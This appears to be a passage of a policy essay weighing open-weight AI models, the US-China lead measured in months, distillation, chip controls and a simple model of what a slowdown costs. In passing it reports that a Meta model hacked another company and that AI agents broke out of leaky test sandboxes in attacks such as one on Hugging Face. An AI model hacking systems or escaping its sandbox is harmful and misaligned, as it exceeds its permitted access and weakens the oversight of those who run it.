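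Zuckerberg opposes restricting foreign open models because he thinks a ban would leave Americans with worse AI and centralize power. He would rather make American open models the best in the world by loosening the rules on training data and protecting distillation. A letter on open-weight models that Microsoft (2026) published in August makes a similar case, warning that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas. Zuckerberg's objection to a ban is well founded, because an American company can run a Chinese model on its own computers without sending anything to China, and banning the model would not slow the laboratory that made it.

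Most of the essay is about concentrated power. Zuckerberg imagines a world where only one person has a superintelligent lawyer and wins cases even when in the wrong. He argues that if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. In cybersecurity, he says, one person with superintelligence could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, they could find and fix the flaws. He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

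The lawyer example works because both sides in court do much the same job under the same rules, but attack and defense are often less evenly matched. Time quotes a critic of the 2024 essay who pointed out that a virus can kill in days while a treatment may take years to deploy. Zuckerberg concedes that there is little precedent for judging biological risk, and proposes controlling dangerous materials and speeding up the approval of new cures. If harmful cases begin to appear, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy". Meta could do that for its next model, but not for copies of the last one that people had already downloaded.

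His remarks on recursive self-improvement also weaken his 2024 answer on misuse, which was that whoever has more compute can keep the rest in check. He writes that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity, and could then outmatch everyone else combined while using only a fraction of the world's compute. If efficiency can vary that much, a big institution's larger data centers don't guarantee that it can keep others in check. His solution is for several laboratories to reach self-improvement at about the same time and devote most of their compute to ordinary people's goals. That would take a good deal of coordination among competitors, and he expects any laboratory that holds back from self-improvement to fall behind.

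Zuckerberg's essay appeared days after one of Meta's models hacked another company. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, asked what made Meta think anyone could control something far more capable. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that people need open models to defend themselves against AI hacking. But he objected that if everyone used models designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit. Open weights let more people decide how to use a model, but few companies can afford to train one that advances the frontier.

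### LeCun's three claims

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, a Paris company working on an alternative to today's language models. He claims that current AI is not dangerous, that openness speeds up progress, and that safety rules benefit the companies already in the lead. These claims are easy to confuse, but someone could accept any one of them and reject the other two.

His view of the danger has hardly changed since September 2023, when he gave written evidence to the Senate Intelligence Committee (LeCun, 2023, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*). He said that language models had limited ability to reason and that even the best AI was far from human intelligence. A child can quickly learn to clear the table and load the dishwasher, he wrote, but no robot could. His remark about reasoning now looks outdated, as Meta promotes Muse Spark Open for complex software engineering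 and multi-step reasoning. An AI system also doesn't need physical skills to break into a computer.

In October 2026, LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that Amodei was "deluded", and dismissed the summer's incidents with AI agents, including the attack on Hugging Face, as "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked of them, and he blamed leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which companies test AI. He may be right that better engineering would have stopped the incidents, but safety then depends on how careful each person running the model is. Publishing the weights greatly increases the number of people who run it, and if OpenAI can't build a good sandbox, many of them won't either.

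LeCun told the senators that by publishing current tools, American developers could improve the leading models faster than adversaries could obtain and build on them. Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, pressed him on how to combine wide access with guardrails. LeCun compared AI to the basic software of the internet, which developers adopted because it was open. He said openness favored America because new ideas spread quickly through places like Silicon Valley.

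Ding supplied some evidence for this claim. He argued that a country gains more from using a technology like electricity or AI throughout its economy than from inventing it first. By his count, 159 American universities met a basic standard for training AI engineers, compared with 29 in China. But he was less convinced that openness was right for specific, powerful models. Warner worried that China's military and intelligence services could learn from anything American companies released.

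*图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人：中世纪邪教* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that LeCun credited DeepSeek's success in January 2025 to openness rather than to China. He also pointed out that DeepSeek had benefited from open research and from Meta's PyTorch and Llama. This is good evidence that openness speeds up progress, but it is also evidence against what he had told the Senate, because the company that made such good use of American openness was Chinese.

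In Paris that February, LeCun said that research done in secret falls behind. So far this hasn't been true of the leading companies, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep their best models closed. But they built those models on decades of published research, and progress might well slow over time if everyone stopped publishing. LeCun would count that as a loss, but someone who thinks AI is dangerous might not. His claim about secrecy therefore helps to settle the argument over a slowdown only if AI isn't dangerous.

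### Weights that nobody can recall

On November 22, 2026, LeCun wrote on X that Amodei had been exaggerating the dangers of AI since GPT-2 to get open models banned and stay in control. He compared this to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic, according to Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*.

GPT-2 offers some support for his argument. In February 2019, when Amodei was a research executive at OpenAI, the company withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to flood the internet with fake news. Guancha reports that Cornell researchers later rated the credibility of its output at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a version half the size that OpenAI had already released. Withholding the largest version had therefore achieved little by then. But OpenAI could still release the model, as it did that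 November, whereas it couldn't have taken the model back if it had released it and the harm had proved serious.

LeCun was replying to a video of Amodei at a Senate hearing in July 2023. Amodei said there that a company running its own model can monitor how people use it, cut off a user or change what the model will do, but loses all of these abilities once it releases the weights. According to the US Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*, he also warned that AI systems on a server could be "stolen or released in an uncontrolled way". Amodei treats both theft and release as ways of losing control, while Zuckerberg treats theft as a reason to accept release.

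Events in June 2026 supported both Amodei and LeCun. On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's October analysis of the government's licensing of AI models. The government could do this only because Anthropic still held the weights. But customers around the world learned that the US government could take away a closed American model overnight, which it can't do to a Chinese model they have already downloaded.

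LeCun sided with Anthropic on that occasion. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that at the VivaTech fair in Paris he likened the order to banning the printing press and said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." The order hit one of the leading companies, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that safety rules serve incumbents, though rules that are costly to follow could still favor those companies. LeCun doesn't oppose every rule. In 2023 he asked democracies to agree on common standards and welcomed the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to the White House.

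Anthropic denies that it ever sought a ban on open models. Even if that is true, LeCun may still have reason to worry. A law requiring developers to be able to monitor a model or shut off access to it would make publishing the weights illegal, even if it never mentioned open source. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the requirement only to models that had shown a dangerous ability in testing. LeCun told the Senate that not every model can or should be open, so the remaining dispute is over which models are too dangerous to publish and who should decide.

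## How much of a lead a slowdown would cost

Amodei thinks America's lead is large enough to allow some delay, while Zuckerberg thinks even a month's delay could be dangerous. They disagree partly about the size of the lead, which several groups tried to measure in 2026.

### The lead in months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. These figures run to about the start of 2026 and are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score.

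Epoch AI converts a gap in scores into months by finding when the leader had the follower's current score. The result depends on how close the two scores must be. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, took the best open-weight model on each day from January to late May and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This test is lenient, because it counts the follower as caught up if it comes out ahead in 5 percent of random resamplings of the benchmark data. When they required the follower to have the higher score outright, the gap grew to six months. The average difference was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, which converts to a gap of almost seven months.

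The choice of tests matters even more. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing center for AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. CAISI used a method from school exams, which assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. It estimated abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then found the American model closest to V4 Pro in ability.

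V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on a set of high school competition math problems. On a software test that CAISI had kept private, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, and a test on which every good model scores near the top can't show which one is ahead. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring all models with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Percentages are also hard to convert into time. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), but a gap that size could be a few weeks of progress on one scale and a year on another.

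The estimates diverged most over Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced on July 16. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of building web pages and other interfaces. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington policy institute, concluded that a gap of six to eight months had shrunk to weeks, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) counted that even on the benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of 35. British and American government testers found K3 well below the frontier at hacking tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* put it at least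 four months behind and guessed six.

Other evaluations reached similar results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, roughly matched an American model from the previous December. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, trails closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's latest model had matched a closed American one within 93 days, though it was still well behind the leaders on another index.

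Four to eight months is a fair estimate of the lead in 2026. The true lead may be longer, because American companies sometimes hold back their best models, and nobody outside can test those. Even a few months can matter a great deal. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. The defenders had about five months to find and repair flaws before *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported an open-weight model with similar skills and weak safeguards.

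### How capability spreads

Chinese developers read the same papers as everyone else, and LeCun attributes DeepSeek's success partly to open American research. Published methods are hard to withhold from one country. But papers often omit the details that make a large training run succeed, so developers who read them still have a good deal of work to do.

Open weights now spread capability mostly from China to the United States. The strongest open models are Chinese, and a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use them widely. Chinese laboratories can still learn from Meta's releases, but they have less to gain from a model weaker than their own.

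A follower can distill a model by training its own on the model's answers to a huge number of questions, without access to the model's weights. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce good answers from scratch. But it works only on models the follower can query, so a laboratory that delays a release also delays the copying.

The House report concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites K3's poor results at hacking as some support for this. If American services refuse many hacking requests, a model trained on their answers would learn less about hacking than about ordinary programming. But K3 could also be weak at hacking because Moonshot didn't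 work on it. Mowshowitz calls K3 "somewhat distilled", but neither that description nor the House report's "much" measures how much China owes to copying.

Theft is even harder to measure, because a successful thief has reason to keep quiet and the victim may never notice. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports accusations of intellectual property theft, but the specific charge against Moonshot is distillation. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights shows that theft is possible, but not how often it happens.

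On October 16, China's government also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including ones for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not using them through a website, app or programming interface. It exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and it promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Foreigners could therefore keep studying, downloading and querying most of what they can access today. The controls would have more effect on methods that Chinese companies have kept private, and they would let Beijing restrict future models if it decided open release was a mistake.

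### Chips

A company that has copied a method still needs compute to use it. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. The figure for China understates what Chinese companies can use, because it counts chips by location and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad.

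Until November, Chinese companies could legally get around the American ban on selling China the most advanced chips by renting time on Nvidia processors in other countries, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued a rule against this. Overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies must now identify their users, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licenses (Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Tang also reports that Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

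Smuggling seems to have been substantial. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The new rule does little about chips already there, but it may slow the next models. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may not do so until 2027, and Moonshot's usual six months between major models could become 12 or more, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026). These forecasts were made within two weeks of the rule. Over a longer period, the shortage could also push China to make better chips of its own.

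### The price of light regulation

In November 2025, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten compared how chips and safety rules affect America's lead. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* assumes that America has ten times as much compute as China. The leading safety bills of that year asked large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Alexander estimated that the testing would cost about $25 million, roughly 0.1 percent of the $25 billion or more needed to train a future flagship model. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time and delay would bring the figure closer to 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits. If training became 2 percent more expensive, America could train a model about 9.8 times the size of China's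 best, instead of ten times.

His figures also allow a rough conversion into time. He equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute advantage, a 2 percent increase in training costs would shorten it by log₁₀(1.02), or about 0.9 percent, which is three to six days. He also considers the possibility that his estimate is off by a factor of ten and that there are ten such rules. If the costs simply added up, training would cost twice as much and the compute advantage would fall to five to one, a serious loss of about 30 percent of the lead in time.

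Chip policy has a much larger effect. Alexander cites projections for 2026 by the Institute for Progress, an American policy institute. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much compute as China that year. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add 10 times as much, and if it sold China advanced chips, about twice as much. Epoch's ratio of seven to one is closest to the projection with usual smuggling, though it counts all chips since 2022, not one year's additions. The November rule should move the ratio in America's favor if officials can enforce it.

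Alexander complains that some people who oppose safety rules because of China, including David Sacks, favor looser limits on chip sales to China. They often reply that selling chips keeps China dependent on American suppliers. He doubts this because China treats making its own chips as a national priority and would probably make them even if it could buy American ones. Even if they are right, they accept that a smaller lead today can be worth a later benefit, as supporters of a slowdown do.

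Some safety rules might even lengthen the lead. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased weights, and chips that reveal their location would be harder to smuggle. Alexander worries more about rules on using AI, such as a Colorado law that would have required schools, hospitals and businesses to assess their AI systems for discrimination every year. He thinks China expects to stay a year or two behind in models and hopes to win by putting AI into factories, drones and public services sooner. A longer lead in models would not help America much if China did this first.

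His calculation is a reply to people who say that disclosure and testing rules will let China win the AI race. It does not cover the slowdown that Amodei wants, let alone a pause. A company that agrees to train more slowly leaves some of its chips idle or uses them for other work, so a tenfold advantage in chips would not protect the lead.

### A slowdown in numbers

A simple model roughly illustrates how much of its lead the leader would lose in a real slowdown. Only the size of the lead comes from measurements. Let *L* be the lead in months. Suppose the leader slows to a fraction *r* of its usual speed for *T* months, and a share *c* of the follower's progress depends on copying the leader.

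During the slowdown, the leader makes *rT* months of progress. The follower makes (1 − *c*)*T* months by itself. Its copying slows along with the leader and brings it *crT* more. Subtracting the leader's progress from the follower's gives the amount by which the gap closes, so the remaining lead is

*L* − (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*)*T*.

A leader that starts eight months ahead and works at half speed for a year ends up two months ahead if the follower copies nothing, and five months ahead if half the follower's progress comes from copying. The table also covers a shorter lead, a complete pause and a sprint, in which the leader works at one and a half times its usual speed. A negative number means the follower has gone ahead.

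| Leader's speed for 12 months | Copied share (*c*) | Lead afterward, starting from 8 months | Lead afterward, starting from 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (*r* = 0.5) | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Half (*r* = 0.5) | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Complete pause (*r* = 0) | 0 | −4 | −8 |
| Complete pause (*r* = 0) | 0.5 | 2 | −2 |
| Sprint (*r* = 1.5) | 0 | 14 | 10 |
| Sprint (*r* = 1.5) | 0.5 | 11 | 7 |

A year-long pause would be a large gamble at any lead measured in 2026, but a short pause would not be. If every American laboratory stopped for six weeks, the country would lose at most six weeks of its lead, and published estimates of the lead differ by more than that.

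Copying shrinks the lead lost in a slowdown and the lead gained in a sprint by the same proportion. If half of China's progress comes from copying America, a year's sprint adds three months to America's lead instead of six. Anyone who says China will get everything anyway therefore has a weak case for hurrying, at least as a way of staying ahead.

Better security and chip controls slow the follower directly, so America would lose less of its lead by slowing down. If half of the follower's progress came from copying and America stopped all the copying, the follower would move at half speed, and America could do the same without losing any of its lead. The autumn's restrictions may test this. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American companies are also restricting distillation. If Chinese progress slows sharply in 2027,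 that would suggest China had depended heavily on American models and chips, although it would be hard to tell which mattered more.

The model underestimates how much of the lead would be lost in a short slowdown, because copying takes time. A follower eight months behind may still be absorbing work that the leader did before slowing down. If that backlog lets it continue at full speed for the first eight months, its copying slows only in the last four. In the example with *c* at 0.5, the gap then closes by five months, leaving a lead of three months instead of five. Distillation probably has a shorter delay, since the follower can start on a new model the day it comes out.

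The formula also gives every month of progress equal weight, which may be wrong if AI speeds up AI research. A leader with better models could then improve them faster, so its lead would grow by itself and each month of delay would set it back more than the last. Claude Fable 5.2 may be a hint of this. In November it beat the previous record on Epoch's index by 5 points, or about four months of progress at the earlier rate, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is only one data point. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research on its successors would slow this feedback loop, so it could set Anthropic back more than two weeks of ordinary delay would.

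Finally, the formula has no term for the follower finding a better method of its own, which could give it the lead even if America never slowed down. Nor does the formula allow for America copying China. If a Chinese laboratory took the lead and kept publishing its weights, American companies could download them the same day, and those companies have more chips to run them on.
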